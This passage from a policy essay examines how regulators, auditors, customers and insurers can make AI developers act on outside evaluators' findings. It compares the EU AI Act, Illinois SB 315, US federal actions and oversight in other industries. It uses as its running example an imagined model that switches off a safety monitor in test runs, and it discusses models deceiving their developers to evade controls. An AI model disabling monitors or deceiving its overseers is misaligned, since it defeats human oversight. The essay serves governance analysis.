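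Take the imagined model that switches off a safety monitor in one in 50 test runs. In Europe, the finding could lead to an order as follows:

1. The company includes the evaluator's report, if available, in its own report to the AI Office and explains why it considers the risk acceptable.
2. The AI Office doubts the explanation and demands more documents.
3. If the documents don't settle the matter, or the EU's scientific panel raises an alert, the AI Office evaluates the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code.
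4. The AI Office and the company discuss remedies. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.
5. If that fails, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

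These powers date only from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office doesn't intend to use them first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". Christoph warns that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. He also notes that under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened cases within months but issued no fines in those early cases during the first year. A slow start therefore wouldn't prove that the AI Office is unwilling to act.

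The public may learn little from this process, because the company sends its explanation to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish it in full. The code gives more protection to independent evaluators who get access after a model goes on sale. A company can't retaliate against those who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts with invited testers set no such limit.

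### What the Illinois auditor checks

Three states have frontier AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), but only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, the Daily Herald reports.

| | EU code and AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 |
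|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Law from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Since January 2026 |
| What must outsiders do? | Evaluate the model, unless an exception applies | Audit the developer's compliance every year | Nothing compulsory |
| What must the developer disclose about outside evaluators? | How their input informed its decision | How far they were involved | How far they were involved |
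| Who enforces it? | The European Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| What is the largest fine? | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Can the enforcer have a model withdrawn? | Yes | The law provides for fines only | The law provides for fines only |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses several of the conflicts of interest in voluntary evaluation. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving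 the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor examines whether the developer followed the law, including its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. It must describe any serious departures and may recommend improvements, but the act doesn't require the developer to make them. A developer that ignored the report could still be fined for continuing to break its framework. The audit duty and these fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

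The act treats behaviour in an evaluation differently from the same behaviour in ordinary use. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to bring it out. The imagined monitor failure would therefore not be reportable if an evaluator provoked it, but might be if it happened while employees were using the model. The exclusion keeps the state from receiving too many reports of routine tests, but it also removes the most obvious way for an evaluator's warning to reach the state before anything goes wrong.

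### Interventions from Washington

Federal officials have less formal authority over evaluations than the European Commission does, but they have intervened more forcefully. CAISI works with developers under voluntary agreements. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within a day, but CAISI could not have ordered it to. Participation is also voluntary under the June 2026 executive order, which allows the government to see new models before release.

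The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes both episodes and concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

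It is hard to tell how much evaluation results contributed to either decision. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The order also provides for classified benchmarks and "trusted partners". There are no established criteria for trusted partners, according to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards, and the government's standards agency would publish criteria for partners.

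The Anthropic case shows that the US government can remove a model from the market quickly. A duty to act on findings is different because it would specify in advance which results require a company to respond and what fix would be enough. An evaluator who found a serious flaw today could report it to officials, but could not predict whether they would do nothing, make a request or block the model.

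### Courts, customers and insurers

The Illinois act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it preserves people's rights under existing law, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill. Someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use an earlier evaluation to argue that the developer knew of the danger. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company to fix a flaw, but it is less useful against a catastrophe, because damages would come too late and might exceed what the company could pay.

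Customers can require a company to act before anyone gets hurt. A government department could refuse to buy a model until an auditor confirmed a repair, and the developer might care more about that contract than about a $1 million fine. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that includes outside audits and a condition that models must meet before the government buys them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan presents its obligations as a list, although they must be met in order and have prerequisites it doesn't state. For instance, a purchasing officer can't enforce an audit requirement until there are competent auditors and a standard for them to apply.

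Insurers could charge more for, or refuse to cover, a developer that leaves a known flaw in place. It isn't yet clear which AI risks they will cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from their policies, and to require developers who sell to the state to have explicit cover.

### What happens after a finding in other industries

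When an inspector finds a significant violation at an American nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends the operator a notice. The operator normally has to reply in writing with the cause, the corrections made and planned, and the date by which it will fully comply. Inspectors, some of whom work at the plant permanently, then check the corrections. If the operator doesn't comply, the commission can fine it or suspend its licence.

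The Belfer Center's study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The rules below vary by industry, but they all set a deadline and provide for someone to check what the company did.

| Industry | Finding | Required or expected response | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, United States | The Food and Drug Administration sends a warning letter about serious problems at a factory | The company replies within 15 working days with its corrections | The agency checks the corrections before it closes the case, and can ask a court to stop production |
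| Aviation, European Union | An airline reports a safety occurrence to the authority within 72 hours | If it identifies a risk, it normally sends a first analysis within 30 days and final results within three months | The authority monitors the airline's action and can insist on more |
| Auditing of public companies, United States | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board criticises an audit firm's quality controls | The firm has 12 months to fix them to the board's satisfaction | If it fails, the board publishes the criticism |

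The audit board's method may be the easiest to adapt to AI because it rewards repair without needing the power to close a company. An evaluator could agree to keep a finding private for a fixed period and publish it only if the developer had not fixed the flaw by then. Security research has similar repair periods, but here publication would depend on whether the fix worked.

None of these systems fits AI exactly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that AI abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about clinical endpoints or aircraft standards. An inspector can usually tell whether a valve meets its specification, but no comparable specification sets how often a model may deceive its developer before the developer has to act.

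The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) argues that assessments against defined standards can be especially effective at prompting action, including compulsory repairs and limits on market access. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, and notes that some new safety practices conflict with established risk management. Lawmakers can now require companies to reply to any serious finding, but requiring a particular repair will be much harder until evaluators agree on what counts as safe.

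### Graded levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

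Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own measures and attach conditions to their conclusions. A conclusion would lapse automatically when a condition no longer held, for example after a major update. A body modelled on the accounting board would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Business groups have opposed compulsory audits as premature, and the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, a summary of comments to an American telecommunications agency. Supporters told the agency that this is small beside the cost of developing the technology, which is convincing for the largest developers. The objection that audits are premature is more serious, though the proposal partly addresses it by limiting the requirement to the first two levels for now.

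The levels measure how confident an auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company's systems are. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, and the company could leave them as they are. The proposal relies on customers, insurers, boards and regulators to react. A graded audit would give them better evidence, but the company would not have to fix anything unless one of them insisted.

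### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification organisations would be licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) argues that each finding should apply only to a defined version and use. Approval of a model for drafting emails would not cover using it to screen job applicants, and a new version would need a new review.

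American lawmakers have quickly taken up the idea of officially approved verifiers. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. In Congress, a draft bill would have CAISI license verifiers, and the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months.

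The paper supports such organisations but warns that the industry could capture them. It regards embedded assessment as an early sign of this, because evaluators who get used to working on a developer's terms may end up asking only the questions that developers find useful. Defenders of embedding can reply that an outsider with no access learns much less. Licensing could help with both problems if the licence included a legal right of access and a regulator, not the developer, could revoke the licence.

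Another worry is that private verifiers would end up making policy. The paper answers that lawmakers should decide which systems need checking and which risks justify intervention, while verifiers report whether a system meets the requirements. This division is sensible, but under it a licence alone wouldn't let a verifier order a repair. A regulator would have to attach a consequence to a failed check, such as a ban on selling the system until it passed.

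### Would a duty to respond make joint design matter less?

A modest duty might give a developer 30 days to accept or dispute, in writing, a serious flaw reported by a qualified evaluator. If the developer accepts the finding, it would say how and when it would fix the flaw, and the evaluator would test the repaired version. If the developer disputes the finding, a regulator would read both arguments and decide whether to investigate. For a flaw found shortly before a launch, the developer would have to reply before releasing the model.

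Such a duty would weaken one argument for joint design, that engineers are more likely to act on the results of a test they helped build. They would have to respond to an outsider's findings too. The choice between joint and independent work would then depend more on which approach is better at finding serious flaws and describing them accurately.

The earlier calculation, in which the share of evaluations that lead to action is *u × a*, shows why. The duty would reduce the difference in *a* between independent and joint evaluations, but not the difference in *u*. Suppose companies then acted on 80% of unfavourable findings, whoever designed the test. If 38% of independent evaluations and 15% of joint ones produced such findings, as in the drug trials, 30% of independent evaluations would lead to action but only 12% of joint ones. If joint teams instead found more flaws than independent teams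 because of their better access, joint evaluations would lead to action more often.

Requiring a developer to answer every serious finding might also make bias worse, because the developer would have more reason to influence what counts as serious, and a joint team would give it more chances to do so. Engineers might settle problems in conversation before anyone wrote them down, which could speed up repairs or leave some unrepaired flaws unrecorded. One safeguard would be to let engineers help with access and elicitation while outside evaluators alone decide what to report.

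The strongest practical objection to a duty to respond is that developers would stop inviting evaluators if every invitation could create legal work. This is a real danger in the United States, where most access is voluntary, but a smaller one in Europe, where the code already expects signatories to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models. A country that wants such a duty therefore probably needs to guarantee evaluators access first, or at the same time.
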